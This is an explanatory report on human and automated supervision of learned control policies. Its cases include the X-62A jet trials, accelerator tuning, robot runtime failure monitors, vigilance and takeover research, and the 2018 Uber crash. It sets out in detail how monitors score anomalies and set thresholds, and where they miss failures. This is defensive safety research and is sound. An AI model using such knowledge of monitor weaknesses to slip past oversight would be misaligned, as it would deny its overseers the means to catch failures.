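### A test jet with a safety pilot

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental flight controls. In 2022 and 2023, learned agents flew it in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Aerospace America reports that these flights included dogfights against human-piloted F-16s.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, published a hazard analysis of a hypothetical test on the X-62A or a similarly equipped Learjet. In the proposed test, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly the aircraft into formation with another jet, which a pilot would fly along a planned path. The design has several layers of protection:

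- A filter changes the network's commands if they would bring the aircraft too close to the other jet or out of the permitted airspace.
- A separate monitor confines the experiment to part of the range of speeds, angles and forces that the aircraft can safely handle. If the aircraft leaves that range, the monitor gives control to the safety pilot.
- The safety pilot can take over at any time, for any reason.

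The pilot's controls bypass both the network and the filter, but the command to take over passes through the monitor, so the disconnect still depends on an onboard computer. The analysis therefore requires the switch that selects between the pilot and the network to default to the pilot if it develops a fault or receives nothing from the filter. It also suggests two to four redundant paths for the pilot's signal.

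Hobbs and colleagues applied a standard method that treats the supervisor as a part that can fail like any other. For each command in the system, they asked what would happen if someone or something gave it when it was unsafe, failed to give it, gave it too early or too late, or kept it up for the wrong length of time.

A takeover could come too late if the pilot is distracted or loses sight of the other aircraft. The analysis therefore requires the pilot to end the test if either lasts too long, even if nothing else has gone wrong. A takeover could also come too early if the pilot doesn't know exactly where the filter and monitor will act, so the crew must review those limits before every flight. An early takeover is safe in itself, but it wastes the test, and the crew may have to fly another.

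The network could also subject the supervising pilot to forces that leave them unfit to take over, even while keeping the aircraft within every limit. A remote operator would not face this danger, but would lose the view through the window that lets a safety pilot check the instruments against the outside world if a sensor fails. The filter and the network can't make that check.

Some of the design's training goals exist mainly to help the pilot. Within 500 feet of the other jet, the network should stay below it so the pilot can keep it in view. Between 100 and 300 feet, it should close the gap at less than 10 feet per second. At that speed, the last 100 feet take at least ten seconds. At 50 feet per second, they would take two, which might not give the pilot time to notice a problem and turn away. These goals are only preferences built into the training. The filter does not enforce them,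 and the analysis requires the crew to tell the pilot this.

In September 2024, the arrangement was reversed on the same aircraft, and software supervised a pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 tests over five flights in which a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and the forces on the aircraft. The software gradually took over some control as the aircraft approached a limit, and returned it when the pilot steered away. It kept the aircraft within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, though the forces briefly exceeded their limit by a fraction of a g. No learned policy was flying, so the tests show that such software works on a real jet but not how it would interact with a neural network.

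### Have Remy

The most recent learned agents on the X-62A flew in a project called Have Remy, which Aerospace America describes from interviews with participants. Throughout 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with the manufacturer Lockheed Martin to train agents to evade missiles. They used simplified simulators and domain randomisation.

Lockheed Martin produced dozens of agents. The best moved on to more realistic simulators. In the most realistic one, the students who would supervise the agents sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in flight, which prepared them as well as the agents. At least five agents then flew on about six flights in the autumn of 2025.

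For each flight, the crew of two took off by hand, then selected an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed a button to start the trial. The agent flew the jet and responded to a missile that existed only in a simulation. The crew watched and took over once the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded its safety limits.

Most of the manoeuvres were familiar, such as rolling upside down and pulling towards the ground, but James Wang, a flight test engineer in the front seat, recalled one unfamiliar left turn. A pilot would normally bank left and pull back on the stick. The agent banked right and pushed, which turned the aircraft left with the crew on the outside of the curve. The negative g-force lifted them out of their seats, and the turn became a dive. Wang called one of the flights "extremely nauseating", so the hazard analysis's concern about impaired pilots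 seems reasonable.

Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said that agents sometimes did things that pilots would not recognise as a standard way to evade a missile. People on board are useful because they can take over when an unusual manoeuvre is still within the written limits but may be about to become dangerous. A crew that took over at every surprise would have learned little about the agents, and one that always waited until a limit was reached would have added nothing to an automatic monitor.

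The participants agreed that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight. Their agreement is encouraging, but they worked on the project, and the article gives no measurements. The tests did not aim to show that the agents could avoid every missile, since escape was impossible in some scenarios.

### Particle accelerators

Particle accelerators are a useful comparison because some of their control tasks are slow enough to involve a person and others are far too fast. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) surveys learned controllers at several accelerators.

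At ARES, a linear accelerator at the German research centre DESY, Kaiser, Stein and Eichler trained policies to adjust the magnets that steer and focus an electron beam. An operator specifies the beam's target position and size, and the policy adjusts the magnets over a few dozen steps, after which the settings stay fixed. Sensors cannot measure the incoming beam or the exact alignment of the magnets, so the researchers varied both at random throughout training. The policies then worked on the real accelerator without further training.

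Two experienced operators tuned the same beam slightly more accurately, but they took about ten times as long. A later study compared a learned policy with Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new setting based on the results so far. In simulation, the policy's typical final error was about a tenth as large. On the real machine, its advantage was smaller, but it still did better in most of the 22 trials.

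The person at ARES sets the goal and can inspect the finished beam before anyone uses it. Such tuning is also slow enough for a person to step in earlier. In a similar task at CERN's AWAKE experiment, about 350 adjustments took half an hour, or about five seconds each. Supervisors still have to watch for slow changes in how the beam responds to the magnets. On the AWAKE electron line, policies tested weeks or months after training needed more steps or failed to reach a good setting because this response had changed.

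At KARA, a ring-shaped accelerator in Karlsruhe, Scomparin and colleagues used a policy to suppress sideways oscillations of the beam. The policy takes the last eight measurements of the beam's position and sends a correcting signal. A small network on a dedicated chip completes this loop in 2.8 microseconds. The beam circles the ring about 2.7 million times a second, or about 675,000 times in the quarter of a second that a person might need to react to a light.

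This speed also made a simulator unnecessary. A controller that acts every 2.8 microseconds can make ten million choices in 28 seconds, while a single speed-limit sign would take more than nine years to make as many. The policy learned from scratch on the real ring while a computer in the control room updated its weights. Every version damped the oscillations faster than the ring's commercial feedback system, though the researchers described the overall performance only as comparable.

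Anzalone reports that none of the accelerator deployments has formal safety guarantees. Engineers rely on penalties in the reward, limits on the size of adjustments, and restarting a trial when the policy breaks a limit. These measures may be acceptable for a beam in a shielded tunnel, but they would be much harder to defend for a machine that shares a road or airspace with people.

### How much time the supervisor has

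| System | What the policy controls | Where it trained | Who watches | Who or what can override | Fallback | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 24 | 67 speed-limit signs | Traffic simulator | Control-centre operators | Software guards; operators can lower the maximum | The nearest limit that the rules allow | 30 seconds per sign, shared among 67 signs |
| X-62A, Have Remy | A fighter jet's flight | Randomised flight simulators | Crew of two | The crew; automatic safety limits | The pilot flies | Seconds |
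| ARES | Magnets that shape a beam | Randomised beam simulator | Accelerator operators | The operators | Tuning by hand | Several seconds or more per adjustment |
| KARA | Oscillations of a beam | The real accelerator | Control-room staff | Staff can end the trial | Conventional feedback system | 2.8 microseconds |

A person can supervise single actions only if there is time to respond to a bad one before it causes harm. Accelerator tuning meets this condition easily. The X-62A meets it partly because the testers gave the crew more time to respond by using height, empty airspace and a restricted range of speeds. A jet that dives at 500 feet per second takes 20 seconds to reach the ground from 10,000 feet, but only four from 2,000 feet. Each crew also watches only one aircraft.

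The Nashville signs act much more slowly than the jet, but their operators have less time for each decision because there are so many decisions to review. This is tolerable because a single wrong limit rarely causes harm by itself. Drivers can see the traffic ahead, and the policy chooses again half a minute later. A fault that persisted for hours would be more serious, but operators would have time to find it.

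At KARA, staff can only supervise the operation as a whole. They can choose the training conditions, decide when to start, study the records and end the trial. Supervision is limited in the same way for any controller that can do serious harm faster than a person can respond. A person with a stop button will not prevent individual errors, so engineers have to slow the machine down, give it more room, or provide an automatic safeguard.

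## How does a supervisor know when to step in?

Even if a machine is slow enough for a person to correct, the person has to notice the problem in time. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports trials in which an operator watched a robot and stopped each failing attempt, typically about two seconds after the failure began. On one task, 11 of 19 test attempts failed, so the operator had good reason to stay alert.

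### Why behaviour and confidence can mislead

Visible behaviour is a late warning because the policy has already chosen an action by the time the supervisor sees it. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReAP* that a robot can look normal when its next action will ruin the task. Many robot policies also choose a short sequence of actions at a time, so the robot may be partway through a bad sequence before anything looks wrong.

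Software could instead call the supervisor whenever the policy's own confidence is low, but this can miss mistakes the policy makes confidently. Many policies assign a probability to each possible action, and the highest probability can serve as the measure of confidence. These probabilities depend on what the policy learned in training. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The car's policy cannot distinguish an ambulance from a large white car, so it drives on when it should pull over. It may do so with high confidence, and more practice in the same simulator would not help.

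Varied actions can be just as misleading. If a robot arm can pass an obstacle on either side, a policy that has learned both routes will sometimes go left and sometimes right. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures whether the proposed actions fall into a few tight groups, which suggests a choice between good options, or scatter widely, which suggests that the policy is uncertain.

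### How runtime monitors work

A runtime monitor takes input such as camera images or the policy's proposed actions, scores how abnormal it is, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The main designs differ mostly in how they calculate the score. Recent tests often use robot arms that learned by imitating people, but Römer and colleagues expect their design to also work for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

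One common score measures how far an observation is from the training data. Römer and colleagues calculate it with two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and engineers train the second to reproduce its output on observations from successful runs. The two outputs are then similar for familiar observations and tend to differ for unfamiliar ones. The monitor adds up these differences over a short period, so a single odd image is less likely to trigger an alarm.

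This approach misses failures in which every image looks ordinary, such as when a frozen camera keeps sending the same normal picture. It can also raise alarms about situations that are unfamiliar but harmless. In Römer and colleagues' tests, an older distance monitor flagged 76% of successful runs.

Another score is based on disagreement among several policies. Engineers train the policies on the same task, give them the same observation, and measure how far apart their chosen actions are. The policies tend to agree in situations that were common in training and differ in others. However, they can all make the same mistake. For example, five driving policies trained in a simulator without ambulances may all keep driving when an ambulance approaches.

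*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that checks for consistency and progress. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions, carries out eight and then makes a new plan. The old and new plans both cover the next eight actions, and a large difference between them over those actions suggests erratic behaviour. A robot that steadily pushes a chair to the wrong place would pass this check, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to judge whether the robot is making progress.

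The progress check is slow and usually works only once the error is visible. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* acknowledges that some failures may fit neither category and that Sentinel detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them.

A monitor can also learn from past failures. Liu and colleagues record successful and failed runs and label each image with a risk, which is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 in the first image of a failed run to 1 in the last. One network learns to estimate this risk from the current image. Another predicts the outcome of the proposed actions, and the monitor estimates the risk of that outcome in the same way. Either estimate can trigger an alarm.

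Liu and colleagues tested this on a real robot. They scored it by averaging the share of failures it caught and the share of good runs it did not flag. It scored 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. Random guessing would average 50%.

Such a detector may miss failures unlike those it learned from. On a task with cups, the monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* caught all six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first. Those four ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. On a stove task, a monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in eight successful runs. Its median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, or roughly when the failure began.

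Some of these detectors use the policy's internal activations, which can reveal a failure before it is visible. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that engineers have to refit such a monitor for each policy, so a software update could also require a new monitor.

### A comparison on surgical tasks

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares several monitors on four surgical tasks, two simulated and two performed by a real da Vinci robot on synthetic tissue. Its own monitor needs no examples of failure, because it learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image normally changes after a given sequence of movements. It then scores how poorly the next actual image fits that expectation.

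The table shows how many failures four of the monitors caught. Those that use images received them from a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Failure | Expected image | Distance from training data | Disagreement among three policies | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Needle slips in the grip | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
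| Blood obscures the view of the needle | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Ring drifts sideways | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Surgical tube knocked out of place | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Camera freezes | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All 320 failed runs | 95.6% | 61.9% | 32.2% | 17.8% |
| False alarms in 80 good runs | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 16.2% |

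On the real robot alone, the expected-image monitor caught 76 of 80 failures and raised no false alarms in 40 good runs. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 7%. Across all four tasks, alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, so they might help a supervisor limit the damage but don't give advance warning.

The monitor would probably perform somewhat worse in practice. It caught 98.7% of the 230 failures that the researchers caused deliberately, for example by forcing the gripper open, but 87.8% of the 90 that arose naturally. Its overall detection rate fell to 46% when a fixed camera replaced the wrist camera. Huang and colleagues note that a dedicated check may be enough for a simple fault such as a frozen camera.

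### Setting the threshold

A low threshold catches more failures but also flags more good runs. Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. Engineers record some successful runs, note the highest score in each, and sort these peaks from lowest to highest. For N runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the peak in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

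where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose there are 19 good runs, and the three highest peaks are 3.8, 4.1 and 4.6. For a 5% false-alarm rate, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest peak, 4.6. A new good run will trigger an alarm only if its peak is the highest of all 20. If the new run comes from the same conditions as the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. If engineers accept a 10% rate, the threshold drops to 4.1.

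Huang and colleagues used 19 runs per task and a 5% rate in the same way. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also bases its thresholds on each run's highest score. A 1% rate requires at least 99 good runs, because a new run has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all 99.

The guarantee holds on average over the sets of runs that engineers might have collected. The 19 runs in an unlucky set could all have low peaks, which would make the threshold too low. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it.

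The guarantee also assumes that future good runs resemble the recorded ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. This makes it weakest in unfamiliar conditions, when a supervisor may most need the monitor. Suppose engineers recorded all 19 runs in dry weather, and rain adds 0.5 to every score. A good run that would have peaked at 4.2 now peaks at 4.7 and triggers a false alarm. Engineers can set a new threshold for rain only after collecting good runs in the rain.

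*Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) reports a similar loss of reliability in a monitor that predicts falls by Digit, a two-legged robot. The monitor, trained on simulated pushes to the robot's back, gave an average of 1.52 seconds of warning and no false positives in tests with similar pushes. With pushes from the side, its false positive rate rose to 13% on runs that ended in a fall. Further training on side pushes nearly eliminated the false positives, but the average warning for pushes to the back fell to 1.18 seconds.

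### Why most alarms may be false

A monitor can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 fails, and the monitor catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good runs. In a million runs, there will be about:

- 100 failures, of which the monitor catches 95
- 999,900 good runs, of which it flags 9,999

The share of alarms that are real is

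95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

or about one in 106. Catching every failure would raise this share only to 1%, so the false-alarm rate matters far more. To make half the alarms real, the monitor could flag only about one good run in 10,500. Guaranteeing such a low rate by the conformal method would require more than 10,500 successful runs, all under the conditions of use.

Laboratory tests can hide this problem because researchers include many failures. In the surgical comparison, 306 of the expected-image monitor's 308 alarms were real, but four fifths of the runs were failures. If one run in 10,000 failed, about one alarm in 260 would be real at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

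If each alarm takes two minutes to investigate, a supervisor in the first example will spend about three and a half hours on false alarms for every real one. Dismissing an alarm without looking would be correct 99% of the time, so the supervisor may reasonably stop trusting the monitor. But if the supervisor ignores half the alarms at random, the supervisor and monitor together will catch less than 48% of failures, down from 95%.

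Requiring two monitors to flag the same run can reduce false alarms. If a second monitor had the same accuracy and its errors were independent, both would flag about 90 failures and 100 good runs in every million runs, so almost half the joint alarms would be real. In practice, the errors will often coincide, because an unusual but harmless scene can set off both monitors.

### Rare alarms or early alarms

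Römer and colleagues tested this trade-off by combining their distance score with their measure of scattered actions. The results below are averages over three simulated and two real-world tasks. The alarm time is a fraction of the maximum run length.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Good runs flagged | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
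| Both scores | Changes during the run | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Either score | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Either score | Changes during the run | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

The last combination catches every failure almost immediately, but only because it flags nearly every run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* therefore ranks monitors by alarm time only if they catch at least 40% of failures and raise no alarm on at least 40% of successful runs.

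How readily an alarm should trigger depends on how disruptive it is and how long the response takes. Römer and colleagues suggest that triggering on either score may be preferable if a failure could directly endanger people. An early alarm is easier to tolerate if it only slows the robot. If it halts a surgical procedure or wakes an engineer at night, a rarer and later alarm may be better. Engineers can set two thresholds, a low one for slowing the robot and a high one for calling a person.

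Some warnings leave too little time for a person to act. A second and a half is enough for software to respond to a predicted fall, but probably not for a distant supervisor. In simulations by Prabhakaran and colleagues, software switched to a recovery controller when the monitor predicted a fall, which prevented 97% of the falls.

### Learning where a policy has blind spots

Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) used human feedback to find errors that a simulation-trained policy cannot recognise by itself. They define a blind spot as an observation for which the policy's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that produce that observation. In the ambulance example, the observation "large white vehicle" is a blind spot even though driving on is usually correct.

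In this method, a supervisor either corrects the policy as it acts or demonstrates the task while software compares the supervisor's actions with the policy's. If the policy cannot distinguish a white van from an ambulance, the same observation may receive conflicting labels, because driving on is acceptable near the van but not near the ambulance. A statistical procedure estimates how reliable the labels are and combines them into one label per observation. A classifier then learns to predict which other observations are likely to be blind spots.

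The researchers tested this in two simple video games, with software acting as the supervisor. In one, a policy had learned to catch falling fruit. The "real" version of the game added bad fruit that the policy should avoid but could not distinguish from good fruit. The bad fruit fell only on the right side of the screen, so the classifier could learn that mistakes were likely there. The method depends on such a clue. If nothing the car can sense is more common around ambulances than around other white vehicles, the classifier cannot learn when the car is likely to make a mistake.

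How well the classifiers found blind spots also depended on the type of feedback. The researchers scored each classifier from 0 to 1, with classifiers losing points for both missing blind spots and flagging safe observations. With a lenient supervisor, who objected only to serious mistakes, the score on new observations in the fruit game was 0.52 after corrections and 0.27 after demonstrations. It was 0.70 when the supervisor judged the policy's actions in randomly chosen situations.

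Demonstrations did worse because the supervisor rarely went near the dangerous situations that the policy would enter. Corrections also missed the worst of these situations because the supervisor steered the policy away before it reached them. In the same way, a careful safety driver may prevent accidents but leave few records of the situations a monitor most needs to learn to recognize.

### Policies that ask for help

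A system with a blind-spot model can prompt the supervisor for help instead of relying on the supervisor to notice a problem. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' games, the system prompted the supervisor for the best action whenever the classifier predicted a blind spot, then returned control to the policy. This earned more reward than running the policy without help, and it took relatively few prompts. However, the supervisor always knew the best action, and the game paused until the supervisor gave it.

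The surgical robot's results suggest how often a robot in use might request help. Its policy for inserting a small tube succeeded in 14 of 20 unaided attempts, so about 30 of every 100 would fail. If every alarm triggered a request, and the monitor detected 87.8% of failures and flagged 2.5% of good runs, there would be about 28 requests per 100 attempts. About 26 would be justified, and about four failures would go unflagged. These figures are illustrative, because Huang and colleagues tested the alarms on recordings and nobody responded to them. The alarms also came after the failures began, so a person would often be repairing a mistake already made.

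These requests are worth answering because failures are common. If the policy failed only once in 10,000 attempts, almost all of the same monitor's requests would be unnecessary. The machine must also be safe while it waits. A robot arm can often hold still, but a car that stops to contact remote staff, as Waymo's cars sometimes do, may block the road.

### Can the robot still stop safely?

A humanoid robot falls over if someone simply cuts its power. Its emergency stop therefore has to run a fallback controller that keeps it balanced and brings it to a stable standing position. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, built a monitor that estimates whether this would work from the robot's current state x. It approximates

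V(x) = the probability that the fallback reaches the standing position in time, without a fall or collision

and raises an alarm when that probability is too low.

The supervisor needs to know both whether the robot is failing and whether it can stop safely, because an alarm about a failure may come after the last moment at which stopping was safe. A robot that has dropped a box but is standing upright in open space can stop safely even though it has failed at its task. If a robot is reaching over a conveyor, an emergency stop could swing its arm into the equipment, even if it is doing its job perfectly.

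Sun and colleagues tested the idea on a Unitree G1 humanoid that picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. They recorded the robot's states during real runs, copied each state into a simulator and ran the fallback stop from there. They then trained a neural network on the results, simulated more stops from states it tended to misjudge, and retrained it. Simulated stops ended in a fall or collision from about 35% of the states sampled at regular intervals from the real runs. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object.

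On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor trained with targeted sampling correctly classified 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail and 70.0% of those from which it would succeed. Targeted sampling used 4,099 labelled states, compared with 6,820 for regular sampling of the same number of training runs, but did not clearly improve accuracy. With regular sampling, the figures were 93.3% and 77.3%.

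The monitor's predictions were checked against simulated stops, so the test did not show how often it would be right about physical ones. The monitor may also inherit the simulator's errors. When the researchers raised the friction in simulation, the share of unstoppable states the monitor recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot's feet no longer slipped slightly as it stopped and the robot was more likely to tip over.

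Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off as in other monitors. In one simulated test, the monitor's most cautious setting recognised 99.4% of unstoppable states but only 62% of stoppable ones. The least cautious setting recognised 81.5% of unstoppable states and 98.9% of stoppable ones. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% on unstoppable states would satisfy SIL 2, an industrial standard of reliability. This claim goes too far, because accuracy on simulated states does not show that the sensors, the computer and the fallback on a working robot are reliable.

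An alarm warning that the robot cannot stop safely also calls for a different response, because pressing the emergency stop at that moment could cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Sun and colleagues suggest adding a second recovery policy that first moves the robot back to a state from which it can stop safely, for example by pulling its arm clear of the conveyor.

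## How well do people perform as supervisors?

When an alarm sounds, someone still has to work out what is wrong and correct it in time. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly with conventional automation, and their results are discouraging for anyone who relies on a person to catch rare failures.

### What automation leaves for people

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate the easy parts of a job, which they know how to specify. The operator is left with the hard parts that the engineers could not work out how to automate, along with the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

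Taking over control requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, and may be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. The operator also takes over only when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

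Knowledge fades in the same way. An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing, and Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly has not had time to do so.

People cannot monitor a system attentively for long when almost nothing happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Engineers also install the controller because it makes decisions faster and uses more information than a person can. A person therefore can't check each decision as the controller makes it and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

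The better the automation works, the less practice its supervisor gets. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also reports a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained by running the plants manually, and that later generations would lack those skills. Today's safety drivers are in a similar position, because they learned to drive in ordinary cars.

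Bainbridge recommended that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods that the person can follow, even if others are more efficient. A neural network does not meet this condition. Her paper is mostly reasoning and contains few measurements of its own.

### Attention over time

Bainbridge's evidence for the limit on attention came from Norman Mackworth, who studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines. In his clock test, a pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second. About two dozen times an hour it jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each half-hour after that.

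Even before their performance declined, rested, motivated observers with nothing else to do missed about one signal in seven. Their signals were also far more frequent than the failures of a policy fit for release. A supervisor who sees one dangerous error a month has much less to keep them alert, though a car veering towards a barrier is easier to spot than a double jump on a dial.

Reliable automation can reduce attention further. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people carry out two manual tasks while software monitored simulated engine gauges and corrected any problems. The software sometimes failed to respond, and the participants had to notice. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. Researchers call the constant-reliability group's behaviour complacency, meaning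 that people check automation too little because it usually works.

The word "complacency" is partly unfair to the participants because it suggests laziness. They had other work, and looking away from a machine that rarely fails is often a sensible use of limited attention. They did much better when monitoring was their only task.

### What happens after a failure

Supervisors who notice a failure may still not understand the situation well enough to deal with it. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), people made navigation decisions for a simulated car with different levels of computer help until the computer failed. After the failure, those who had worked with full automation made decisions more slowly than those who had worked manually.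 They had perceived the relevant facts about as well but understood them less.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined this experiment with 17 others, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the outcome. The correlation is +1 if the outcome rose with every increase in automation, −1 if it fell with every increase, and 0 if there was no consistent pattern.

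| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as reported by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped in routine work but hurt after a failure. The correlations measure how consistent these effects were, not how large, because they use only the rank order of the results. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance.

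The trade-off was steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only provides information with automation that also selects actions. The correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure, though the second figure seems to come from only two of the six experiments. If it holds up, it is worrying for supervisors of learned control policies, because these policies select every action.

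In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. This is a fair objection to using the correlations to forecast performance at a power plant. But it doesn't show that experienced staff would be unaffected, and operators can misunderstand a failure in more ways at a real plant than in a laboratory task.

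### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

For cars, researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the takeover request, or the event that requires a response, until the driver starts to steer, brake or otherwise take control. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

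A driver with a hand on the wheel may still need many seconds to understand the surrounding traffic and steer steadily. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the positions and relative speeds of the other cars. Accuracy for positions stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, while accuracy for speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. In a driving simulator, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer steadily again.

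| What the driver has achieved | Time | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Started to steer or brake | 2.7 seconds | 85 metres |
| Learned where the other cars are | 7 to 12 seconds | 220 to 375 metres |
| Judged their relative speeds | 20 seconds or more | 625 metres or more |
| Returned to steady steering | 35 to 40 seconds | 1,100 to 1,250 metres |

These times come from different experiments, so they don't describe a single driver. A driver can brake for an obstacle straight ahead without fully understanding the surrounding traffic, but changing lanes to avoid it requires knowing what is in the next lane and how fast it is moving. A driver given five seconds' warning may respond promptly but make a bad decision.

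Drivers' situation awareness under automation depends heavily on what they are doing. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of the evidence, found that both kinds of automation reduced situation awareness, compared with manual driving, when drivers were busy with other tasks, but could improve it when researchers asked drivers to look out for objects on the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis of systems that require constant supervision, describes the earlier evidence as mixed. Some studies report many more glances away from the road when the automation is on, while others do not. Automation seems to allow and encourage inattention, but drivers do not always become inattentive when using it.

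### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes both the software and the operator in detail. It does not describe the controller as simulation-trained, but the operator's task would have been the same with a simulation-trained controller.

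| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The label switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and the software predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | The software places her partly in its lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
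| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still held back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although operators often encountered them.

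The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had a good view of Herzberg once the car left a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, and could have stopped in time by starting to brake within 1.9 seconds. This estimate is cautious because it subtracts the full braking time from the 3.9 seconds, although a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at constant speed. The report's figures for speed, distance and grip give the driver about 2.6 seconds to start braking. That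 is close to the average takeover time, but Uber required operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake, so an operator who was watching should have been faster than average.

### The company's decisions

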